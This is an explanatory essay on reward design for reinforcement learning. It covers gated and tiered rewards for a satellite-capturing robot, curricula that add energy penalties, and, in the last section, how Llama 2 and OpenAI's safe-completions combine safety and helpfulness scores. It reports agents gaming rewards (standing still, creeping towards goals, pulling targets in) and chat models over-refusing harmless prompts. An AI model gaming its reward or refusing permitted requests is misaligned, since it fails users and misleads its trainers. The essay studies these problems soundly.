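The approach term needs no gate because its kernel peaks at the stand-off distance. With σ = 0.25 m, the servicer receives 37% of the maximum reward at both 0.20 m and 0.70 m. A reward that increased as the gap closed would encourage a collision, and a flat reward inside some radius would let the servicer stay anywhere within it.

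The two arm terms use the proximity gate and its complement:

r_arm = 5·(1 − g_p)·r_still + 10·g_p·r_track

Far from the target, the arms earn reward only for staying still, and close to it, only for following the faces. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe the total reward available to the arms as roughly constant because the two multipliers add up to 1. But the weights are 5 and 10, so the total at least doubles as the servicer closes in. This imbalance is useful because a servicer that stayed back to collect the easy stillness reward would miss a larger one. The terms for a steady base also need the gate, because without it the servicer could earn them from the start by never setting off.

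### Detumbling pays only with a good grip

A second gate, g_c, measures the quality of the contact. Each disk gets a centring score χ = exp(−e²/σ_c²), where e is the distance from the contact point to the centre of the face and σ_c is 0.10 m. The contact term combines this score with the pressing forces f of the left and right disks, in newtons:

r_contact = g_p·[tanh(f_L/5)·χ_L + tanh(f_R/5)·χ_R]

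The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off near 1, so pressing harder than about 10 N adds almost no reward. The contact gate g_c is half of r_contact, and the detumbling terms are multiplied by g_c·g_p.

At the stand-off distance, two centred disks that each press with 11 N give a multiplier of 0.91. If both press with the same force on corners of the cube, where they could not hold it against its spin, the multiplier is 0.04. One centred disk with the other arm idle still gives about 0.45, because the formula averages the values for the two arms instead of multiplying them, which would require both arms to press. However, a single disk would push the floating target away, so the physics of the task still partly requires both arms.

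The reward terms therefore form a cascade. Detumbling earns reward only with centred contact, which requires arms that track the turning faces, and tracking earns reward only once the base has closed in. Only contact and proximity multiply the detumbling terms, but tracking is also a condition in practice because an arm that does not follow its face cannot keep its disk centred there.

A cascade could make cold start severe, since an untrained policy would have to complete every earlier stage before it received any reward from the last one. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this with the same kind of head start as in the stacking task. Training begins with the servicer already at the stand-off distance from a non-rotating target, so the proximity gate is open from the first step. The range of starting distances and spins then widens, but training continues to include close starts throughout.

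The servicer could also exploit the approach term by reaching out and pulling the target in. Because the servicer can be ten times as heavy as the target, this would shorten the distance with little effort. The gate on the arm commands is meant to prevent this.

### What the gates contributed

In 1,000 simulated trials with random masses, distances and spins, one trained policy reached and gripped the target every time, and brought it to rest in 99.5% of trials. The median time was 5.9 seconds. In the five failures, the policy kept its grip but did not hold the rotation below the limit for the whole final second.

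To measure what each gate contributed, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues retrained the policy with a plain sum of the same terms in place of the reward gates, with ungated arm commands, or with both changes. Propulsion here means the total change in velocity the thrusters supply, a measure of fuel use.

| Reward gates | Arm-command gate | Success | Grip lost | Propulsion (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
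| Yes | Yes | 99.5% | 0% | 0.045 |
| Yes | No | 97.3% | 0% | 0.189 |
| No | Yes | 92.1% | 0% | 0.727 |
| No | No | 54.6% | 10.8% | 0.707 |

The robot gripped reliably with either kind of gate but failed badly without both. With the arm commands still gated, the additive reward succeeded in 92.1% of trials, which is better than the paper's account of conflicting objectives would suggest. But it used 16 times as much propulsion, so the reward gates mattered more for efficiency than for success. The paper mentions no repeated training runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. It also doesn't test a strict reward gate, so the table only compares soft gates with no gates.

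### How much more the next stage should pay

A gate controls when a stage pays, but the designer also has to set the amounts. Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward* (2024), propose a rule for this. They sort all states into k tiers, from worst to best, and give every state in a tier the same reward. The rewards must satisfy

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)^(k−1) ≤ 0

None of the rewards is positive, so those below the top tier penalize each step short of the goal. Staying forever in a tier with reward r gives a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). The rule therefore makes a single step in one tier worse than staying forever in the tier above. With γ = 0.5, five tiers could have rewards of 0, −5, −15, −35 and −75. With γ = 0.99, the same construction gives 0, −5, −505, −50,505 and −5,050,505.

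The main proof covers three tiers, called obstacles, background and goals, and assumes that a rollout effectively ends at an obstacle or a goal. It needs only a weaker form of the rule:

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

Reaching the goal after t steps is worth γ^t·r_goal plus the background rewards collected on the way. One more step of delay changes this by

γ^t·(1 − γ)·[r_background/(1 − γ) − r_goal]

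which is negative under the rule. The matching expression for obstacles is positive, so the return always rises when the agent reaches the goal sooner or hits an obstacle later. It follows that the optimal policy is *Pareto-optimal*: no other policy does at least as well on both counts at every time horizon and better somewhere.

Putting the rewards in the right order does not guarantee this. In a small grid world with lava, Zhou, Raman and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava below empty squares and empty squares below the goal. Of the resulting policies, 90.5% were worse than some other policy in this sense.

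The guarantee is weaker with more tiers. The argument treats lower tiers as obstacles and higher ones as goals, even though the agent can leave them. The theorem for this case rules out only a policy that visits the worst tier no more often and every other tier at least as often. Its proof uses the order of the rewards but not their spacing.

The experiments used grid worlds. On the 1999 flag-collecting task, tiered rewards led to faster learning than either a fixed penalty per step or potential-based shaping built from the same tiers. They also did better on three navigation tasks with image input. Adding tiers usually helped, but in a maze of four rooms performance fell beyond five tiers. Zhou, Raman and colleagues suspect a numerical problem, because they had scaled all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, which left the upper tiers almost indistinguishable. With nine tiers and γ = 0.99, the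 rewards for the two best tiers would differ by about 10⁻¹⁴.

That problem would be serious for robots, which act many times a second and so need a γ close to 1. The spacecraft policy was trained with γ = 0.995, and at that value the rule would require each tier's penalty to be at least 200 times that of the tier above.

### Measuring progress inside a stage

López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning*, space the stages evenly and add finer feedback within each one. In their method, DEMO3, the simulator supplies the number of the current stage, k, and a learned score adjusts it:

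R = k + β·tanh(δ_k(z)), with β ≤ 1/3

Here z is a compressed description of the camera images and joint readings, and δ_k is a network for stage k. The network learns to recognize states from which the robot went on to a later stage, using a few demonstrations and the robot's own attempts as training data. The reward stays between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2, so progress within a stage never brings more reward than reaching the next. The reward is continuous within a stage, but the gate between stages is strict because the stage 2 network contributes nothing until the robot enters stage 2.

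López Escoriza and colleagues tested DEMO3 on 16 simulated tasks in four families, with 5 to 100 demonstrations per task. It had the highest success rate in three families and a close second in the fourth. On five tabletop tasks it averaged 76%, compared with 34% for MoDem, an earlier method that also learns from demonstrations. Much of the gain came from pre-training on the demonstrations and replaying them often. The learned staged reward mattered most on long tasks such as inserting a peg. On two of the hardest tasks, dividing the work into two stages worked almost as well as a full hand-written reward.

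Even and exponential spacing can lead a robot to take different risks. Suppose a robot in the second of three stages can try once for the third, and failure permanently returns it to the first. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 50%. With tiered rewards of −1.1, −0.1 and 0, which satisfy the rule for γ = 0.9, the chance must be above 91%. The wider spacing makes the robot less willing to risk losing a prerequisite it has already met, but it could also deter an unskilled learner from attempting the next stage.

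DEMO3's networks learn alongside the policy, so the same state can earn different rewards at different times in training. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration and Stable Planning for Sparse-Reward Manipulation from Limited Demonstrations* identifies this as a moving-target problem that makes policy learning more vulnerable to the model's errors.

A physical robot has no simulator to track its stage. *SARM2* (2026) trains a classifier to recognize which of 22 basic types of action is under way, and a second network uses that classification to assign a reward at every step. *WoVR+* (2026) gives each stage of a long task its own completion criterion and its own reward model, which uses three camera views. It also starts practice from recorded moments when reference runs entered each stage, much as in the 2017 stacking work. A learned stage detector introduces the risk of unlocking the next reward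 when a grasp only looks secure on camera.

### Why soft gates suit control tasks

Physical tasks offer plenty of partial credit because distance, force, speed and alignment all vary continuously. Even a small improvement in one of them lets the learner tell two unsuccessful rollouts apart. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues justify smooth reward gates by saying that the learning signal is differentiated through them. But they train with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that does not differentiate the reward, so the benefit must come from these graded differences between rollouts.

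Robots can also lose a prerequisite after meeting it. The friction grip on the satellite lasts only while the disks keep pressing. When the target spun well beyond the training range, at up to 0.65 rad/s about each axis, success fell to 79.8%, and grip failures accounted for 38.6% of the unsuccessful trials. A gate that stayed open after the first contact would keep rewarding the servicer for the target's slow rotation even after the servicer had lost its grip.

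Any gate that checks the condition at every step avoids this, whether strict or soft. A soft gate also lowers the reward early enough for the policy to correct a slip. As a disk slides from the centre of a face, its centring score drops to 0.78 at 5 cm and 0.37 at 10 cm, and the reward falls with it. A strict gate with a threshold at 10 cm would give the full reward up to that point and none beyond it.

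Soft gates are also less sensitive to measurement noise. A 1 cm error in the estimated distance changes the spacecraft's proximity gate by at most about 0.08, but the same error near a strict threshold could switch the arms on or off.

The width of the transition must still be chosen carefully. If κ were ten times as large, the proximity gate would be 21% open at the farthest starting distance. The arms would then earn reward for tracking a target that is out of reach and would have some of the freedom they need to pull it in.

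### A strict gate on the safety limits

The same spacecraft has strict gates on some of its safety limits. During training, breaking a limit carries a chance of losing all later reward. That chance depends on how large the violation is compared with the largest recent violation of the same limit. The base should move no faster than 0.01 m/s while the disks press on the target, but it travels at about 0.1 m/s during the approach. If this limit applied throughout, the largest recent violation would be 0.09 m/s, from the approach. Exceeding the limit by 0.01 m/s during capture would then carry only a 3% chance of losing the reward.

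Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore use two limits, a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only when a disk is touching the target. The same drift now carries a chance of about 50%, partly because they also doubled the maximum chance. They chose a strict gate for the tight limit because a smooth gate would let through a little of the large violation from the approach and distort the scale again, much as GRPO's normalization magnifies a small leak.

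The experiments tested a single limit that switched between the loose and tight values on contact, but not a smooth gate. This limit still had only one scale, and success fell from 99.5% to 23.8%, a larger drop than from removing both the reward gates and the arm-command gate.

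## Adding reward terms as training progresses

Robotics researchers often use a reward curriculum to hold back penalties for energy or jerky motion until the policy has learned its task.

### How a penalty can stop a policy from learning

Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem with simulated pedestrians. Each one must walk to a goal and pays for the energy it uses, which per kilogram of body mass is

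2.23 + 1.26·v² watts

at a speed of v metres per second. Standing still costs 2.23 watts, and walking at the most efficient speed, 1.33 m/s, costs 4.46. An untrained pedestrian moves at random and rarely arrives, so it pays the standing cost until time runs out, plus the cost of moving. It has never experienced the saving that comes from arriving early, but it does score better whenever it moves less. Training therefore slows it down until it stops.

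Standing still is then a *local optimum*, meaning that a much better policy exists but small changes to the current one make it worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that standing still can also be the best policy outright. Their rollouts last 20 seconds, so by the formula above, walking at 1.33 m/s uses less energy than standing only if the goal is within 13.3 m. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the energy used by standing later in the rollout counts for less, and the limit shrinks to about 7.5 m. A curriculum can get a policy past a local optimum by giving it a better starting point, but it doesn't change which policy is best under the final reward.

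The same problem occurs in robotics. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that learned to stand still because doing so reduced several penalties at once. Multiplying the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1 fixed this. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021) reports that training on the full objective from scratch was so unstable that some models had success rates near zero.

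### Learning the task first

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) systematically studied a two-stage curriculum, and Freitag and colleagues revised the paper in 2026. Both versions use two networks. The *critic* estimates how much discounted reward will follow an action, and the *actor*, which is the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimates. The underlying algorithms, TD3 and SAC, store past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it.

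Training proceeds as follows:

1. The policy trains on the task term alone.
2. A signal indicates that it has learned the task, or has stopped improving.
3. The behaviour terms enter the reward.
4. Training continues with the same networks and the same stored experience, but with the rewards of old samples brought up to date.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | r_task + w·r_behaviour | (1 − w)·r_task + w·r_behaviour |
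| Switch signal | The critic's rating of the actor's choices passes a threshold | The average task reward stops rising |
| Entry of the new terms | At once | Linearly, over 200,000 steps |
| Test tasks | 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, one mobile robot | 12 from the Control Suite, one mobile robot, four robot-arm tasks |
| Random seeds | 4 | 3 |

### Choosing when to switch

In the 2024 version, training on the Control Suite switches to the second stage once the critic's rating has stayed above 50 for 20,000 steps. How hard this threshold is to reach depends on the discount factor, because a constant reward of r per step adds up to a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). A rating of 50 therefore corresponds to a reward of 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99, used with SAC, but only 0.05 at γ = 0.999, used with TD3. The task reward is at most 1 per step, so the threshold was much harder to reach with SAC.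 The mobile robot needed different thresholds again. Freitag and colleagues list this dependence among the method's limitations because it affects when, and whether, the second stage begins.

The 2026 version needs no target score. It fits a line to the recent history of the average task reward and switches once the slope stays close to zero. Because the curve is also flat before learning begins, the average must exceed 1.5 times a random policy's average. This safeguard is weak on hard tasks. If a random policy averages 0.02, anything above 0.03 is enough.

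Freitag and colleagues compared this signal with two thresholds and with fixed switches after 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million of the 2 million training steps. All performed about equally except the earliest fixed switch, and even that beat training on the full reward throughout. The exact timing of the switch seems to matter little once the policy has had time to learn the task. The two threshold methods had the highest task rewards, but this was partly because scores on a swimming task stayed too low to trigger the switch, so the policies there never had to economize on movement.

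### Old experience and old value estimates

The reward stored with each step becomes out of date after the switch. Training on it would teach the critic to ignore the new penalties. The 2024 version therefore stores two rewards for every step, one with the behaviour terms and one without. The 2026 version stores the task and behaviour scores separately and recalculates their weighted sum as w rises.

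Correcting the samples doesn't correct what the critic has already learned from them. Suppose a skilled policy earns 0.8 per step from the task, and its movements incur an unweighted penalty of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate of this policy's value is about 80 before the penalty is added. At a final penalty weight of 0.25, the reward per step is 0.75·0.8 − 0.25·1 = 0.35, so the correct value falls to 35. After an abrupt switch, the critic's estimate is about 45 too high, and the actor relies on such estimates while the critic relearns. If the weight instead rises over 200,000 steps, the correct value falls by only about 0.2 per thousand steps.

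Both papers report experiments that erased the networks or the buffer at the switch to find out which part of the first stage matters. In the 2024 paper, erasing the networks sharply reduced performance, while erasing the buffer made little difference. Freitag and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from the trained networks. In the 2026 paper, either reset made training unstable, but performance ended at a similar level. The gradual transition may explain the difference, because a fresh network has time to relearn the task while the penalties are still small. The 2026 paper gives a similar explanation for the buffer, which refills with useful experience while w is low. However, the 2026 test used only two seeds and two tasks, so it is weak evidence for the paper's claim that sample reuse is critical for stability.

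### Gains and failures

The curriculum helped most on tasks that the policy could learn without the penalty but struggled to learn with it. In one Control Suite task, a two-jointed finger must keep an object spinning. On this task, with the heaviest penalty in the 2024 tests, SAC scored −118 when trained on the full reward and 630 with the curriculum. The benefit was small for balancing a pole, which requires small movements anyway, and absent on tasks that the policy could not learn even without a penalty. In an easier finger task, the curriculum lowered SAC's average from 293 to 11, but scores varied too widely across seeds for the difference to mean much.

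In 2026, Freitag and colleagues reported these averages:

| Tasks | Measure | Full reward throughout | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, w = 0.25 | Success | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, three weights | Success | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Control Suite, w = 0.5 | Task reward, maximum 1 | 0.419 | 0.594 |

The first stage can also teach a habit that is hard to undo in the second. In one of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' scenarios, pedestrians have to wait for a moving car to clear their path. Pedestrians who were first rewarded for progress towards the goal learned to rush in front of the car. After the switch to an energy-based reward, their average energy score was 111, compared with 85 for pedestrians trained on energy and progress from the start (lower is better). In the other four scenarios, a curriculum ending in the energy reward gave the best result.

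### Abrupt and gradual switches

Adding a reward term abruptly resembles a strict gate that depends on the training step instead of the prerequisite score. Adding it gradually resembles a soft gate but, unlike a soft gate, does not help the policy learn the prerequisite. The main advantage of adding it gradually is that the critic has time to adjust.

Freitag and colleagues compared an instant switch with linear and S-shaped (cosine) increases over 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps on five tasks. The results were similar, with a slight tendency for longer transitions to do better. The researchers had expected abrupt switches to be fairly safe because the task reward remains part of the final reward, so the old and new objectives partly overlap.

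A switch is riskier when the new reward replaces the old one. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a cabinet task, first with frequent rewards for progress and then with a sparser reward closer to the real task. They also tried to soften the switch with a potential-based term that used the old critic's value estimates as the potential. The table gives average success over eight seeds.

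| Schedule | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Abrupt switch after a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Abrupt switch after a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Short warm-up, then softened switch | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The softened switch lost nearly all its gains by the end. Wu and colleagues warn that an immature critic can feed stale or noisy estimates into the new reward, and that results varied greatly between seeds. Because the experiment added the term all at once, it doesn't show how a gradual change of weights would have performed.

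A drop in performance when the reward changes can be temporary. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents often did worse when their goal changed but recovered quickly. Some showed no drop, because the new goal had a feature they had already learned to pursue.

### Adding guidance late

Designers who use extra rewards as guidance usually provide them early and withdraw them later. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), for example, describes rewarding a robot for approaching its goal and then tapering that reward as the policy improves. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse, rewarding agents at first only for reaching the goal and later also for getting closer to it. The idea comes partly from Edward Tolman's experiments, where rats that had explored a maze without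 food did better than the others once food appeared.

The added reward is potential-based, with a potential that rises as the distance to the goal shrinks. It therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged, unlike a penalty for energy. Park and colleagues tried adding it after about a twelfth, a sixth and a quarter of training. On a task in which a robot arm must reach a randomly placed target, average performance was:

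| Schedule | Score |
|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0 |
| Both rewards throughout | 64.2 |
| Distance reward added after 1/12 of training | 65.5 |
| Distance reward added after 1/6 | 65.7 |
| Distance reward added after 1/4 | 94.2 |
| Distance reward removed at any of these points | 0 |

Only the latest of the three switching times clearly beat using both rewards throughout. The best switching time differed between tasks, so comparing the best of three schedules with a single alternative favours the method. In a lunar landing task, adding the distance reward late scored 168.9, compared with 139.7 for using both rewards throughout. Adding it after a sixth of training scored only 63.4, with very large variation between runs.

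The arm's score of 0 with the goal reward alone suggests that it learned little about reaching the target in the first stage. Any benefit from that stage probably came from the variety of the arm's early movements, which is also Park and colleagues' explanation. SAC, the algorithm used for the arm, encourages such variety by also rewarding randomness in the policy's actions.

Their algorithm does not update stored rewards after the switch. This is less harmful here than with an energy penalty. If a fixed share of samples included the distance reward, the average reward would include the same shaping at reduced strength, which still leaves the best policy unchanged. In practice the share varies between states and over time, so the critic's targets can still be inconsistent.

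### Losing the task after the switch

A behaviour term changes which policy is best, and after adding the term, a curriculum does nothing to keep the policy working on the task. Freitag and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that policies that succeeded in the first stage sometimes got worse in the second.

Their 2026 results include what looks like a severe case. On the robot-arm tasks, the curriculum kept success close to 100% at a final weight of 0.25, but at 0.75 success was nearly zero with or without the curriculum. The curriculum's first stage is the same for every final weight, so the curriculum policies had presumably learned the tasks and then stopped completing them. Raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.75 makes the penalties nine times as large relative to the task reward.

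A simple calculation shows when this can happen. If a skilled policy earns B per step from the task and incurs a penalty of E, while a motionless one earns and pays nothing, the skilled policy is better only if

(1 − w)·B − w·E > 0, or w < B/(B + E)

With the earlier figures of 0.8 and 1, the limit on w is about 0.44. At w = 0.5, the skilled policy earns −0.1 per step and would do better to stand still. A gradual schedule only postpones the problem. If w rises linearly to 0.5 over 200,000 steps, standing still becomes the better choice after about 178,000 steps.

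Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed the loss directly in an experiment where 40 pedestrians crossed a circle. The first stage rewarded progress towards the goal, and the second penalized energy use. When the progress reward ended at the switch and nothing penalized a failure to arrive, the pedestrians soon went back to standing still, even if they still received a one-time reward for reaching the goal. They kept walking if the progress reward remained or if their policies were trained without discounting. A penalty for the distance left at the end was less reliable. When it was calculated on the assumption that the pedestrian could cover that distance at the most efficient speed, the pedestrians learned to creep towards the goal and take the lenient penalty.

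Freitag and colleagues kept their mobile robot's reward of 10 for reaching the goal outside the weighted sum so that the behaviour terms would not outweigh the task. Reaching the goal ends the rollout, and at w = 0.5 the behaviour terms can total as much as 0.75 per step. If the goal reward were halved to 5, it would be worth less than seven steps at the maximum behaviour reward. When they tested that version with SAC, collecting the behaviour rewards without completing the task became the better policy.

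A schedule can also go backwards. In *GeCCo* (2025), a legged robot must make a series of planned contacts with its feet. Some penalties grow when the robot completes at least ten stages in a rollout and shrink when it completes fewer than five, so a robot that loses the skill is penalized less. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) instead raises the reward for a stage when two cooperating robots start to regress.

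These schedules respond only after performance has fallen. A gate within the rollout, like those in the spacecraft's reward, would remove the incentive to give up the task. If the energy penalty were gated, a robot could escape it by failing, so the designer could replace the penalty with a bonus for saving energy, multiplied by the task score. A motionless robot would then earn nothing, whatever the bonus's weight, so even an unskilled policy might not need the first stage. Neither Freitag and colleagues nor Kwiatkowski and colleagues compare their curricula with such a gate.

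## Safety as a condition for helpfulness in chat models

A chat model can satisfy a safety requirement on any prompt by refusing to answer, so safety is an easy prerequisite for the harder goal of helpfulness. If safety earns a separate reward, the model may learn to refuse everything, much as a robot given a bonus for grasping a cup may hold it without lifting it. A less extreme result is *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Meta and OpenAI have both published rewards in which credit for helpfulness depends on safety, but the two rewards treat refusals differently.

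### How Llama 2-Chat switched between two scores

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its chat model Llama 2-Chat. Annotators chose the better of two responses in over a million comparisons, and Meta used their choices to train two *reward models*, networks that score a response. One gives a helpfulness score R_h and the other a safety score R_s, both between 0 and 1. Meta kept them separate because the two goals can conflict, which makes it hard for one network to judge both. The last stage of training used PPO with this reward:

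R = R_s if the prompt has a safety tag or R_s < 0.15

R = R_h otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might draw unsafe responses, and on these only the safety score counts. On untagged prompts, the rule is a strict gate on helpfulness with a safety threshold of 0.15, except that the safety score counts only below the threshold. A response with a safety score of 0.16 therefore gets the same reward as an equally helpful one with a score of 0.99.

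Meta then converted the reward to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), standardized it and subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model. The conversion keeps responses in the same order but stretches the ends of the scale. Raising a safety score from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.84, so on tagged prompts a slightly more cautious response can earn a much higher reward.

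However, the safety score can favour a careful explanation over a curt refusal, even on a tagged prompt. This is because both responses were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, and Meta made the safety model better at ranking such pairs by adding 10% helpfulness data to its training set.

### What a misclassified response earns

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, meaning that 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that the threshold misses receives its full helpfulness score. A safe response that falls below the threshold receives less than 0.15, however helpful it is.

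If a harmless prompt is tagged by mistake, a useful answer gets no more reward than a refusal with the same safety score. If a harmful prompt is left untagged, only the threshold guards against rewarding an unsafe answer.

False alarms probably make up a larger share of flagged responses on ordinary prompts, where unsafe responses are rarer. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety comparisons were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of safe responses. At that rate, if 1% of responses to ordinary prompts were unsafe, about nine in ten flagged responses would be safe. The true share may be lower, because safe answers to ordinary questions are probably easier to recognize.

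### How safe-completions multiply the scores

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, to decide whether to comply or refuse. When asked how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, o3 gave full details if the question was worded neutrally but refused if it sounded more suspicious. The new method judges the safety of the response instead of the user's apparent intent.

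Training first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models then grade each final response:

- **Safety, s**, is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Borderline, low-severity violations score in between.
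- **Helpfulness, h**, also runs from 0 to 1. A response can score highly by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example with a clear reason for declining and a useful alternative.

The reward is the product

r = h·s

This is a soft gate on helpfulness with the multiplier m(s) = s. Safety adds no reward of its own, so a safe but unhelpful response scores close to zero. OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards were closer to an additive design. According to The Decoder, a language model graded how well a response followed a set of safety rules, and OpenAI combined that grade with the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

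### Four responses to one question

Suppose a user asks a *dual-use* question, one whose answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The table gives invented scores for a bare refusal, a safe partial answer and an unsafe full answer. The last row repeats the unsafe answer with a small error in its safety score that moves the score past Llama 2's threshold. The Llama 2 figures are rewards before conversion to log-odds.

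| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum, 50% safety | Sum, 30% safety | Llama 2, tagged | Llama 2, untagged | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Unsafe full answer | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unsafe answer, misjudged | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

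If the misjudged answer is excluded, the weighted sum ranks the partial answer first when safety has between about 35% and 92% of the weight. The unsafe answer ranks first below that range, and the refusal ranks first above it. Llama 2's rule ranks the refusal first if the prompt is tagged and the partial answer first if it isn't. The product ranks the partial answer first without a tag or a choice of weight.

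On an untagged prompt, raising the unsafe answer's safety score from 0.10 to 0.20 increases its reward from 0.10 to 0.95. Under the product, the same change only doubles the reward, from 0.095 to 0.19.

Both the product and the untagged rule rank a bare refusal below the unsafe answer. Under Llama 2's untagged rule, the refusal passes the gate and is scored on helpfulness, where it does poorly, while the unsafe answer fails the gate and is scored on safety, which gives it a slightly higher score. The product ranks the refusal lower only because the unsafe answer has a safety score of 0.10, and a definite violation, with a score of 0, would rank last.

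The product also lets a model trade some safety for helpfulness. An answer with a safety score of 0.60 and a helpfulness score of 0.90 would earn 0.54, more than the safer partial answer. A strict gate with a threshold of 0.8 would give it zero. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar trade in an evaluation score that multiplies the two qualities. In its language-learning test, a model with 0.825 for safety and 4.706 for helpfulness scored 3.884 overall, while one with 0.990 and 3.990 scored 3.650.

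### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completions with refusal training in two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, which resembled OpenAI's o4-mini, only the safety training differed. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, data and general ability. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. A reasoning model graded every response as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

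In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones, though safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal activity. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scoring scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores at least 2. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

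The unsafe responses were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

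| Pair | Training | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Production | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Production | Safe-completions (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of multiplying the reward terms. The safe-completion model also learned from different examples in the first stage, and the paper does not compare the product with a strict gate or a weighted sum.

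### Does a safety gate reward over-refusal?

A common objection to strict safety gates is that they make refusal the least risky choice. If the safety grader might reject a useful answer, the model risks losing all its reward by answering, whereas a refusal almost always passes.

Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a chance u of failing the safety check, while a refusal has a helpfulness of 0.2 and always passes. With a safety score s of 1 or 0, the average rewards are:

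| Reward | Answering | Refusing | Answering pays more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, s + 0.5h | 1.5 − u | 1.1 | u < 40% |
| Strict gate, s + 0.5·s·h | 1.5·(1 − u) | 1.1 | u < 27% |
| Product, s·h | 1 − u | 0.2 | u < 80% |

The objection holds for a strict gate combined with a separate reward for safety, because the model then stops answering at a lower level of risk than under the additive reward. Removing the separate safety reward raises that level by much more than the strict gate lowers it.

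A tolerance of 80% is dangerous on a harmful prompt, though, because an answer that fails three times out of four would still have a higher expected reward than a refusal. Rewarding indirect help reduces this danger. If a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.6 for helpfulness, answering has a higher expected reward only when the risk of failure is below 40%.

Another way to discourage gambling is to subtract a penalty C from the helpfulness score of every unsafe response. Answering then beats the bare refusal only if u is below 0.8/C, which is 8% when C is 10. *BSO* (2026) notes that this objective enforces strict safety as C grows without limit. But the threshold for u then shrinks towards zero, so even a small chance of a false alarm makes refusing the better choice.

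Defenders of the gate reply that the reward still favors the more helpful of the responses that pass. This helps only if the policy sometimes produces a response that is both safe and useful. Suppose a GRPO group under the product reward contains five definite violations, worth 0 each, and three bare refusals, worth 0.05 each. The refusals get advantages of +1.29, so training encourages them. If the partial answer from the earlier table replaces one refusal, it gets +2.62 and the two remaining refusals get −0.14. OpenAI's first-stage examples should help because they teach the model to give partial answers before reinforcement learning begins.

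Some over-refusal comes from the training data. Meta trained six versions of Llama 2-Chat on the same helpfulness data but with increasing amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 samples. Average helpfulness did not fall, but false refusals became more common. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, and were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

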